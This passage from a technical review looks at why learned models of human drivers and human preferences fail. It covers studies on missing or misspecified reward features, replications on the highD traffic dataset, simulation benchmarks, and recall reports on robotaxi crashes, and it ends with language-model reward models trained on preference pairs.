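The reward model again did better at first. With enough data the network caught up for most of the drivers, but it never overtook the reward model, even though the reward model's assumptions were now false.

The robot did better because an error in the reward model happened to compensate for a weakness in the robot's planner, which looks only a few steps ahead. The model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. Suppose that the robot loses 2 units of reward over those few steps if it merges in front of her, because she doesn't give way, but gains 10 units later. An accurate model would predict the loss of 2, and the planner doesn't count the later gain, so the robot would wait. A model that wrongly predicts she will slow down might predict a gain of 1, so the robot would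 merge and finish 8 units ahead.

A verifier using the same model would get no such benefit. It would predict a larger gap than the aggressive driver leaves and might approve a merge that ends in a collision. The experiment measured the robot's total reward, which includes a collision penalty among several terms, so a high score doesn't mean a safety verdict based on the same predictions would be right. Some tasks hardly test prediction. In an earlier version, the robot approached from behind to make the driver move out of its lane, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

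A further test applied the models trained on the original driver to the altered drivers. The reward model generally transferred better. Myopic, panicking and bounded-control drivers were slower, which made the robot's merge more rewarding than with the original driver. The driver who dislikes cars in her blind spot is the clearest case of a missing feature, but she behaved so much like the original driver that both models kept their performance. The missing feature therefore did little harm in this scene, though it could do far more in a scene where it determines whether she speeds up.

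Swamy and colleagues expect that networks would usually perform better given enough data of the right kind. Their altered drivers are guesses about how people might differ from the model, and the experiment does not measure how common any of them is on real roads.

### Estimating whether any available reward fits

A robot that could tell when its features are inadequate would at least avoid learning the wrong lesson. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* tests a way to do this by adding a *confidence parameter* β to the noisily rational model:

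P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β·R).

When β is 0, the person picks trajectories at random, and when it is large, she nearly always picks the best one. If one trajectory has a reward 1 higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 but only 1.01 times as likely at β = 0.01. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights w. After each new demonstration, the robot multiplies its current belief in each pair (w, β) by the demonstration's probability under that pair, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1.

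If some weights w explain the demonstration well, the robot's belief moves to those weights and a high β. If none do, the belief moves to low values of β, where all weights give nearly the same predictions, so the robot learns almost nothing about w. Doubling the weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so the method fixes the length of w at 1. The experiments used 19 directions for w and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, with 1,500 sampled trajectories to approximate the probabilities.

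Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot's reward model used three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to the right weights with high confidence. In the other two, the cup passed too close to the laptop. Pooling all twelve still gave the right weights, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration.

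The researchers also asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, although the robot had no feature for this. From one starting position, the method worked as intended, giving a low β and not clearly favoring any weights.

#### When another feature explains the behaviour

From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants followed the same instruction but took paths that ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in what it inferred from their demonstrations. Its confidence was also low when all twelve demonstrations were pooled, though it slightly favored the laptop explanation.

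This is *reward misidentification*, in which the learned reward fits the behaviour for the wrong reason. As in the two-feature example, a correlation in the data lets one feature substitute for another. The instruction and feature list were the same for both starting positions, so the geometry of the task determined whether the missing feature was detectable. An engineer who records drivers on one stretch of road cannot control that geometry and may not know which features it makes correlate.

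Confidence can also be low when no feature is missing. The robot had a feature for keeping the cup near the table, which added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path. The best trajectory by that measure lowers the cup to the table immediately and then slides it along. Most participants lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them, so a single demonstration looked inefficient. Pooling all twelve demonstrations recovered the correct weights. The paper notes that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people make mistakes.

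#### Deciding how much to learn from a push

Another twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it once while it moved. Updating the full belief takes too long during a movement, so the robot estimates β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. For example, if a squared effort of 1 is enough to lower the cup, a push with a squared effort of 2 wastes 1 unit and one with a squared effort of 10 wastes 9. The estimate of β for the second push is one ninth as large. That push was probably meant for something else, such as turning the cup upright.

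Estimated β was higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The 521 degrees of freedom reflect the number of measurements, which came from only twelve participants, so the result is weaker evidence about people in general than it may appear from the p-value.

The robot then uses β to decide how far to move its weights. Written for rewards, the update rule is

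new w = old w + α · P(explainable) · (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)),

where Φ gives a trajectory's feature totals, α sets the step size, and P(explainable) is the probability that the robot's features can account for the push. The standard rule sets this probability to 1. If it is 0.1, the weights move a tenth as far.

A user study, again with twelve participants, compared the two rules. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's feature set included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Participants watched the trajectory they were supposed to teach, which let the researchers measure *regret*, defined here as the difference in feature totals between that trajectory and the one the robot carried out.

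Estimating β reduced regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made practically no difference when it was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning. The published statistics for that result, F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046, don't match, but that F value with those degrees of freedom would still give a p-value of about 0.02.

The method stops the robot from changing its height when someone tries to straighten the cup, but it doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright. Unlike a robot, which can ignore a push it can't interpret, a verifier has to account for the driver, although it can widen its predictions when β is low.

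The reliability of a warning depends on how often features are missing, which the study fixed at half of the tasks. The update rule likewise starts with equal probabilities that a push is explainable or unexplainable. Suppose a detector flags 80% of actions that involve a missing feature and 10% of those that don't. If half of all actions involve one, 89% of its warnings are correct. If only 2% do, 14% are correct. An engineer would need field data to know which case is closer to the truth.

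### Adding a learned feature to a driving model

A missing feature still has to be supplied after it is detected. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues kept four hand-coded driving features (lane position, speed, heading and collision avoidance) and added a fifth, computed by a small neural network. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparison queries about how an autonomous car should drive near another car that changes lanes. The researchers used 70 of each person's answers to train the network and 30 to choose the best versions of it, then tested the result on 75 new queries, the same for everyone.

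The learned feature improved prediction for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. On a 75-query test, a 2% gain is fewer than two queries, so the smallest gains could easily be chance. The overall pattern is unlikely to be chance, because if gains and losses were equally likely, at least 14 of 15 drivers would improve in only about one in 2,000 studies. Some of the gain may come from the weights on the hand-coded features, which training also readjusted.

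These results help explain why the people in Sadigh's study had such similar weights after ten queries each. Katz and colleagues asked ten times as many, and with the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories were still almost identical for everyone except one person, who had often chosen cars driving backwards. When they added a learned feature trained on the same answers, the trajectories differed between people. This suggests that the hand-coded features were the main cause of the similarity, though some of the differences may be noise from training a network on 70 answers.

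The network could only use the information its designers gave it. Its inputs were the autonomous car's position across the road, heading and speed, and its distance to the other car. Distance is the same whether the other car is ahead or behind, so the learned feature was symmetric. When the researchers added the gap along the road divided by the difference in speed as an input, the network for one participant learned to favour being in front, but this didn't happen for every participant.

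A flexible feature can also go wrong in ways that a hand-coded one wouldn't. With the learned feature, the best trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions for 14 of the 15 participants. The exception was the participant whose predictions hadn't improved. A verifier that used this participant's implausible driver model would produce spurious counterexamples.

The accuracy figures also provide little evidence of how well the model handles manoeuvres that no combination of the hand-coded features favours. The researchers generated every trajectory, in both the training and the test queries, by maximising some such combination, so those manoeuvres probably do not appear in either set.

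### Teaching one feature at a time

A person who knows which feature the robot is missing can teach that feature directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* introduces the *feature trace*, a movement that starts where a feature is strongest and ends where it is weakest. To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot can learn the feature from the order of the states along the trace, so she doesn't have to give any numbers.

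A trace with 31 states, the average in the reward-learning tests, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces provide about 4,650 comparisons. The method trains a neural network to give the earlier state in each pair the higher value, while giving all the starting points similar values and all the end points similar values.

An expert taught six features to a real robot arm, and the researchers compared the learned features with the true formulas at 10,000 positions. Four traces were enough for simple features such as height above the table. A feature that penalised passing between two objects was much harder to learn, and ten traces captured only its general shape.

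The researchers then compared taught features with deep IRL, in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. When one of three features was missing, teaching the robot that feature gave a reward closer to the truth than deep IRL did for every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Deep IRL's error didn't fall steadily as demonstrations were added. Taught features also gave more accurate rewards overall when the robot started with no features.

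More accurate rewards didn't always produce better behaviour. When the robot started with no features, the two methods' trajectories did not differ significantly in true reward across all three tasks combined. A significant difference appeared only when the researchers left out the simplest task, where the reward depended only on height above the table and deep IRL did just as well.

Twelve people new to the method also taught features, using a mouse to move a simulated arm. When only one feature was missing, their traces still led to a better reward than deep IRL did with an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. When the reward depended entirely on features that novices had taught, the method had no reliable advantage. The pandemic had forced the study online, and several participants blamed the interface. All of them had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features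 to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out for themselves what the robot is missing.

The arm's position and orientation were also often correlated in the traces, so networks that received both had difficulty learning which one mattered. The main results therefore come from networks that received only positions or only orientations. Choosing between them requires someone to know in advance what the feature depends on, so part of the designer's original task remains.

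### Features whose importance changes with context

With a fixed weight, a feature matters equally in every situation, but distance to a stove should matter only when the stove is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) addresses this with *calibrated features*. A network takes the original feature and the full state and returns an adjusted value, so every distance from a cold stove can count as equally acceptable. The reward is a weighted sum of these adjusted values.

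To learn the adjustment, the robot asks a person which of two states better respects a particular feature, rather than which state is better overall, and allows "equally" as an answer. The answer depends on how context affects that feature, not on how much the person values it relative to others. The robot can therefore reuse the adjusted feature for someone with different priorities, as long as context affects the feature in the same way for both people.

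In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as methods that learn the effect of context implicitly, and was up to 15% more accurate when only five to ten queries were available. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 earlier queries that every method received to learn the features. If two methods each used 100 earlier queries and then needed 50 and five preference queries, their totals would be 150 and 105. The saving grows each time the robot reuses the features for a new task.

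The simulation also favoured the method. The true rewards were weighted sums of context-adjusted features, the form the method assumes, and in the tests where context affected only one feature, the method was given the identity of that feature. Even so, it sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off.

Twelve real people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They rated the adjusted features above the originals. Ratings improved between 25 and 50 queries, then levelled off.

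Their preferences also varied. Six of the twelve wanted broadly the same behaviour around people, while the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. The participants disagreed about how context should change the features even though they all had the same list. So a single model of drivers in general could be wrong about many individuals even if it had every relevant feature.

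### Demonstrations that neglect a feature

People may also fail to show something they care about. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the distance to the laptop vary. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own confidence parameter, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(β₁w₁Φ₁ + β₂w₂Φ₂ + …).

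Only the product of β and w affects behaviour. If β₁ is close to zero because the person wasn't paying attention, the demonstrations look the same as if w₁ were zero because she didn't care. No number of similar demonstrations can separate the two explanations.

The method uses simulated trajectories to establish how much a feature would vary between demonstrations if the person were controlling it, and flags features that vary more. It then shows the person which feature is in doubt, for example with a message about uncertainty over how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When fitting the weights, it uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the rest.

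A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then up to five more demonstrations. Asking about the feature the method had identified recovered the true reward better than asking about random features. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good in other respects tended to keep the cup low anyway.

Twelve people then took part in a study with a real robot arm. They gave three extra demonstrations per task in each of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The researchers measured the change in true reward as a fraction of its full range among the test trajectories.

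| Before the extra demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |

The differences are small, about 4% of the range, but consistent enough to be significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). Extra data without an explanation made the learned reward slightly worse, even though participants knew all four goals and received a reminder before each condition. The gain with an explanation combines the effect of the explanation itself with a change in the method, which gave the original and new demonstrations different weights for each feature only in that condition. The explanation also always named the right feature, so the study tested how people respond to a correct diagnosis, not how often the robot would make one.

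Correcting for a person's inattention helps a household robot learn what its owner wants, but an engineer verifying a car should use this approach with care. The engineer needs to predict what the orange driver will do, so if that driver tends to neglect the gap beside her, the model should include that neglect. Asking drivers to demonstrate again while concentrating on the gap would produce a model of unusually careful people.

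### Learning from when people intervene

In shared control, the person's decision to step in is part of the behaviour a verifier has to predict. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 people to study when they interrupted a robot and how they changed its path. Each correction yields two kinds of comparison. The path the person chose should be better than the one the robot was about to follow, and the robot's behaviour should have been getting worse before the interruption, either steadily or after an initial improvement.

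A single intervention yields many timing comparisons. If the robot takes 20 steps before the person intervenes, comparing each step with the next gives 19 pairs, and comparing every earlier step with every later one gives 190. These pairs are far from independent, because they all follow from one decision to intervene and from the assumption that the person's opinion of the robot was falling.

These people's true reward functions are unknown, so Wang and Fitzgerald can't measure the error in the learned values directly. Instead, they test whether the values help identify a person's goal and forecast corrections. Comparisons based on the new path were particularly good for identifying goals, and comparisons based on timing were good for forecasting corrections. Using both kinds of comparison worked well on both tests, including for people whose data wasn't used in training.

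Forecasting is the more relevant test for a pilot who shares control with a computer, because the aircraft's safety may depend on when she takes over. But the timing of an intervention can reflect slow reactions or divided attention as well as dissatisfaction. A model that counts every delay as approval could predict that a distracted pilot is content with a descent she hasn't noticed.

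## Tests on recorded traffic and evidence from deployed vehicles

The true rewards of drivers on public roads are unknown, so researchers can only compare a model's predictions with what people did. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) made this comparison for the driver model of Sadigh and her co-authors in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*. They chose that model because Sadigh's team had published enough mathematics and code to reproduce it, and they knew of no earlier test of it against natural driving.

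### A replication on German motorways

The recordings come from highD, a public dataset that researchers recorded with camera drones above German motorways at six locations. A typical recording covers about 400 metres of road, and a car stays in view for 14 seconds on average. Siebinga and colleagues used software to find every car that changed lanes exactly once, to the left, in 57 of the recordings. They treated each of these 5,581 lane changes as coming from a different driver and fitted a separate set of weights to each.

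The reward had four hand-coded features: speed, lane centre, road boundary and other vehicles. It did not include heading, which hardly varies on a motorway. Some recordings had no speed limit, so the researchers used the highest speed a car reached as its driver's desired speed. The constants that shape the other three features were the same for every driver. The researchers tried 36 combinations of these constants on the first 15 lane changes and kept one that gave the most human-like manoeuvres. Two of its three constants were the smallest tried, so smaller values might have worked better, although the researchers considered their lower limits close to the smallest plausible values.

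The study had to exclude lane changes to the right. German drivers must use the right-hand lane when it is free, so they usually move right because the lane is empty, not to avoid a collision. None of the four features represents this rule, so no choice of weights could account for it. Excluding these cases avoided an error that would matter in verification, because a car moving right can also take the white car's gap.

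Siebinga and colleagues then put each fitted driver back at the start of the recording it had learned from and let it drive for as long as the person had. It also had perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go. Both conditions favoured the model, which would normally have to deal with new scenes and guess what other drivers will do. Fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, and the other 3,279 gave these results:

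| What the fitted driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If failed fits count as failures, the method reproduced the person's manoeuvre in only 24% of cases. Even this figure doesn't account for false alarms, because everyone in the sample changed lanes and a model that always predicted a lane change would have scored 100%.

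The fitted drivers that did change lanes left smaller margins than people do. On average, people were 1.05 seconds behind the car in front when they crossed the line, and the fitted drivers were 0.85 seconds behind. The average inverse time to collision, which rises as a collision gets closer, was 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the fitted drivers. At constant speeds, these values correspond to collisions about 5 and 2 seconds away. The fitted drivers that stayed in lane mostly closed in on the car ahead and tailgated it, whereas people's gaps drift back and forth around a preferred distance.

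A falsifier built on this model could report false counterexamples or miss things real drivers do. If the model predicts a collision where the real driver changed lanes safely, the falsifier reports a counterexample even with δ set to zero. If the model predicts that a driver will stay behind a lorry, the search includes her pulling out only if δ is large enough to cover the error.

### Why so many fits failed

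The fitting method approximates the likelihood with a formula that contains the logarithm of a determinant, which describes how the reward curves around the recorded actions. The logarithm is undefined if the determinant is negative. Siebinga and colleagues found that this can happen when the search tries a positive weight on the speed feature, which would mean that the driver likes to depart from her desired speed. In 97% of the failed cases, the slope for the speed weight at the starting weights pointed toward a positive speed weight and was at least ten times as steep as the slope for any other weight. This was true of none of 100 randomly chosen successful cases.

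The feature could cause this when a driver is stuck behind a lorry. She drives for most of the recording below the top speed she reaches later, when she overtakes. The fit assumes that drivers set their speed directly, so it treats her slow driving as a choice.

With only the speed feature, the noisily rational model makes her speed normally distributed around the desired speed. The most likely weight is then

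w = −1 / (2 × average squared shortfall in speed).

For a constant shortfall of 5 metres per second, w is −0.02, which is so close to zero that a search starting from −1 could easily overshoot into positive values and fail.

In this simplified case, forcing the weight to stay negative would fix the fit, but the model would still misrepresent the driver. A weight of −0.02 describes a driver who hardly cares about her speed, whereas this driver does care and is held up by the lorry. Siebinga and colleagues leave open whether the feature is unsuitable for real traffic or the weights only needed a constraint on their signs, so we can't count every failed fit as evidence against the feature.

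### Separating features, data and other causes

The collisions are easier to explain. The feature for other vehicles depends only on position, and it lowers the reward within a fixed area around each car. A person who pulls out into a busy left lane often enters such an area, and the model can fit this behavior only if the feature has a low weight. In the simulation, moving left still lowers the fitted driver's reward somewhat, so the driver stays in its lane, and the low weight does too little to keep it from hitting the car ahead.

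This resembles the earlier example, in which a model that had only one of the two features, closeness or closing speed, learned a misleading weight. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing the distance-based feature with one based on time to collision, which depends on both distance and closing speed. They also note that fitting the weights can make a poor feature more harmful. They would expect a model with hand-picked weights mainly to mistime its lane changes, but the model with learned weights crashed.

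Limited data probably played a smaller part. Siebinga and colleagues accept that having only one lane change per driver may explain some of the mismatch, but they expect more data to help only slightly. Their design supports this view, because they tested each model in the same scene that supplied its data, where estimation error should matter least. Some error could remain even there, because if a driver never came near the edge of the road, the data would leave the weight on that feature poorly determined. This may help explain why some fitted drivers left the road.

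Some problems come from the short planning horizon rather than from features or data. The fitted drivers planned five steps ahead, which is 0.2 seconds at 25 steps per second. The simulation limited sideways acceleration to 1.63 m/s², so a car travelling straight ahead could move about 3 centimetres sideways within that time, on a road with lanes about 4 metres wide. The fitted driver therefore starts a lane change only if the first few centimetres already increase its reward. A person may join a slow queue in the left lane to get past a lorry further ahead, but no weights can produce this behaviour in a driver that plans only 0.2 seconds ahead. The same features might produce it with a horizon of ten seconds.

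The dynamics also changed between fitting and testing. The fit assumed that drivers control their speed directly, while the simulated drivers controlled their acceleration. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that such a mismatch could be a problem. The acceleration limits came from the extremes in the dataset and allowed 20 m/s² forwards, enough to reach 100 km/h from a standstill in 1.4 seconds. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't brake for a simulated driver who behaved differently from the original.

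The study therefore shows that the feature list was inadequate, most plainly for the keep-right rule, but it does not show how much of the 41.7% of crashes and road departures the features caused. Rerunning the test with a horizon of several seconds would help separate the causes, but Siebinga and colleagues leave this to future work. The study is also a single replication of one model. Siebinga and colleagues say that an IRL model with other features would need its own validation, and they did not measure how the errors would affect any particular controller.

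### Adding a feature for unpredictable neighbours

In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) avoided several of these problems. They planned the whole seven-second manoeuvre at once, fixed the sign of every weight and learned the weights from many drivers' pooled lane changes. Two of their five baseline features measured the distance to another car relative to speed rather than distance alone. The data came from highD and two American motorways, I-80 and US-101.

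They hypothesized that people keep further away from erratic drivers. They measured how erratic a car was by how wrong an existing neural network for predicting vehicle motion had been about that car over the previous 0.2 seconds. Two additional features used this error to make an unpredictable car count as if it were closer.

The data were divided into seven sets by road and level of congestion. On the lane changes held out for testing, the extra features reduced the average distance between predicted and actual paths in all seven sets, by 1% to 14%, with a weighted average of 5.86%. Across the 163 test cases, the error fell by roughly 0.3 metres from about 4.4 metres.

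Samavi and colleagues point out that any extra feature sufficiently unrelated to the old ones might have improved the fit. Overfitting alone is an unlikely explanation, because the model also improved on separate test data. Some overfitting did occur, though. On two of the US-101 sets, the gains were 31% and 25% in training but only 14% and 8% in testing. A more serious possibility is that unpredictability is a proxy for something else that drivers respond to. A car that suddenly accelerates or changes lane is hard to predict, but a driver may respond to the acceleration itself. In one scene, the car ahead sped up and pulled away, and the model with the new features kept a cautious distance that the human driver did not, because it treated the acceleration as erratic.

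The improvement is good evidence that the baseline list was incomplete, but weaker evidence about what it lacked. Both rewards also include the distance to the target lane, so the test assumes that the driver has already decided to change lanes. It therefore can't show how well either reward predicts whether a driver will pull out at all, which Siebinga and colleagues' model predicted so badly.

### Traffic prediction in 2025 and 2026

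The leading traffic models are now neural networks that don't depend on a short list of reward features. They learn to continue recorded traffic, much as a language model continues a text. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark run by the robotaxi company Waymo, a model receives about one second of real traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The realism score, between 0 and 1, combines measures of how cars move, how they interact and how well they keep to the road.

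Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list scores from the 2025 test, including these:

| Model | Realism score | Distance error of the closest version (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Every road user keeps a constant velocity | 0.3985 | 7.51 |
| Lu and colleagues' own model | 0.7145 | 1.80 |
| SMART-R1, the best model listed | 0.7855 | 1.30 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 0.8330 | 0 |

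*AutoWorld* (2026) reports a slightly higher score of 0.7865, which is 89% of the way from the constant-velocity score to the score of the recorded traffic. On nuPlan, another driving dataset, its simulated traffic had a collision rate of 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next best method. A verifier that relied on this traffic would still encounter many crashes that real drivers would have avoided.

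As with the cut-ins described earlier, a high average can hide failures in rare scenes. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, a researcher's account of a workshop, Cornelisse (2025) says the field now models ordinary driving well but still struggles with rare, high-stakes conflicts, probably because data on them are scarce and sensitive and because people respond to them in different ways. Cornelisse also finds it hard to tell how much better a score of 0.78 is than one of 0.76. The distance error is a lenient measure too, since it counts only the closest of the 32 versions.

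#### More data and a remaining floor

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied how prediction improves with scale. Working at Waymo, they trained 84 networks on 447,000 hours of driving to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at a time. The best achievable loss, which measures how improbable the model found what people did, followed

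loss = a·Cᵇ + L∞,

where C is the amount of computation, b is negative and L∞ is a constant that remains however large C becomes. With ten times the computation, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. Predictions improved for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists alike, though at different rates. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found similar gains from larger models on Waymo's public dataset, provided there was enough training data.

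Part of the constant L∞ may be true randomness in what people do, which no model can remove. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect three other contributors: the limited size of the dataset, overlap between its examples, and the basic information the networks received about each scene. For each road user, the networks received position, heading, velocity and size. If a pedestrian's glance reveals whether she is about to step into the road, a network that doesn't receive this cue has to model her decision as random, however large the network is.

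Larger networks also failed less often in simulation, where Baniodeh and colleagues adapted them to control a car for 30 seconds among recorded and simulated road users. A failure could be a collision or much faster or slower progress than the human driver had made, so the total doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

Uneventful behaviour such as driving straight ahead dominates the training data. *SAIL* (2026) reports that the accuracy of learned predictors drops sharply in rare, safety-critical scenes, and argues that rarity alone is a poor way to find these scenes because it ignores collision risk and the complexity of manoeuvres. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) used a collection of unusual scenes to test systems that plan a car's own path. For three conventional models, the mean distance error was 1.4 to 1.8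 times the median, which suggests that they made very large errors in some scenes. Models that reason before acting did better, but their typical scores still corresponded to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

#### Where hand-coded rules remain

Lu and colleagues still use hand-coded rewards, but only to steer simulated traffic. Their network takes four numbers for each road user, which set its preferences for safety, staying on the road, low speed and gentle acceleration. The result can depend heavily on the formula. When they steered drivers towards better road-keeping, the score rose by 0.61 on a measure adjusted for the difficulty of the scene, fell by 0.12 on a direct measure of leaving the road, and hardly changed on a measure based on distance from the lane centre. An early version scored very well on low speed by making 76% of the steered road users stall.

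Other simulators consist almost entirely of hand-written rules. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) tested SUMO, a widely used program with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. One of them sets how eagerly drivers keep right, a rule that Siebinga and colleagues' model lacked. On the 2024 version of Waymo's benchmark, SUMO scored 0.653, while SMART, the best learned model in the comparison, scored 0.751. SUMO's distance error was 5.83 metres, against 1.54 metres for SMART.

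The comparison was closer over 60 seconds. SUMO had a lower off-road rate than SMART (0.7% versus 2.1%) but a higher collision rate (0.47% versus 0.35%). TrafficBots, another learned model, had a collision rate of 25%. In one SMART simulation, cars turning left failed to give way to oncoming traffic and several collided. SUMO has explicit right-of-way rules for such junctions, but its pedestrians can walk only on predefined pavements and crossings, so it can't simulate someone crossing elsewhere.

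### Mispredictions by deployed vehicles

A similar gap contributed to a fatal crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had equipped with its own driving system killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a dry road with street lighting. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. But it "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News.

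Smart Cities Dive reports that the system switched between several labels for the woman and didn't predict that she would cross, because she was not at a crossing. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, after 4.4 seconds of tracking had produced no useful prediction. Among the official findings, this is the clearest case of a missing category, which more recordings of people using crossings would not have supplied. Human supervision also failed, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

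Later cases come mostly from recall reports, which companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In early 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise explained that its system had relied on the expected behaviour of the bus's front section, which was no longer in view, and had braked too late. NHTSA said the defect affected up to 300 systems and might cause them to mispredict articulated vehicles in general, including tractor trailers.

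Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles.

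The configuration could be "exceptionally rare", as Waymo called it, and still lead to two collisions within minutes, because every car in the fleet ran the same software and the pickup stayed on the road after the first collision. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but they would not have shared an identical model of it. A safety estimate that treats each car's errors as independent would greatly underestimate the probability of such a pair of collisions.

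An overconfident prediction was also the problem in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, describes what could happen when a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped. At more than 40 miles per hour, a Zoox robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, plan its own path accordingly and be unable to avoid a collision when the car stopped. It is not unusual for drivers to creep forward and stop. A planner that allowed for both possibilities could have slowed down until the driver's intention was clear, whereas the planner in the lane-change example always relies on a single predicted response.

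It isn't possible to tell from these reports whether the features or the data were at fault. Cruise and Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, and Zoox listed the misprediction itself as the cause. None of the reports describes how the prediction model worked, how many similar cases it had learned from, or how many of its predictions were correct, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Some recalls that look similar involve a different kind of failure. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), for example, concerns a detection failure in which cars might move off after losing track of a person lying beside them.

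Predicting danger too readily can also hurt people. NHTSA investigated Zoox after four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or motorcyclist. Zoox said in its recall that the software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", which increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

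## Reward models trained on large preference datasets without hand-coded features

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, train reward models on tens or hundreds of thousands of human choices between answers to the same prompt. Each reward model is a large neural network that learns its own features from these choices. These models predict judgments about text, not driving, but few other models of human preferences have had so much data or testing. That makes them useful for studying the limits that remain without hand-coded features.

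### Learning from pairs of answers

Most of these reward models use the noisily rational model of comparison queries, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The reward r is now the network's score for an answer instead of a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))),

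averaged over all pairs. For each pair, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

Suppose the network scores two answers 1.2 and 0.7, and the annotator picks the first. The model gave that choice a probability of 62%, so the loss is 0.47. Training pushes the scores apart, and once they differ by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had picked the second answer, the loss would have been 0.97 and training would have raised the second score relative to the first.

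A reward model's score usually comes from a final layer that combines numbers computed inside a language model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, trained a network with eight billion parameters on 95,017 preference pairs, then read 49,152 numbers from it for each answer, compared with the driving model's five features. Such internal numbers can reflect properties of an answer that nobody wrote a formula for, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs.

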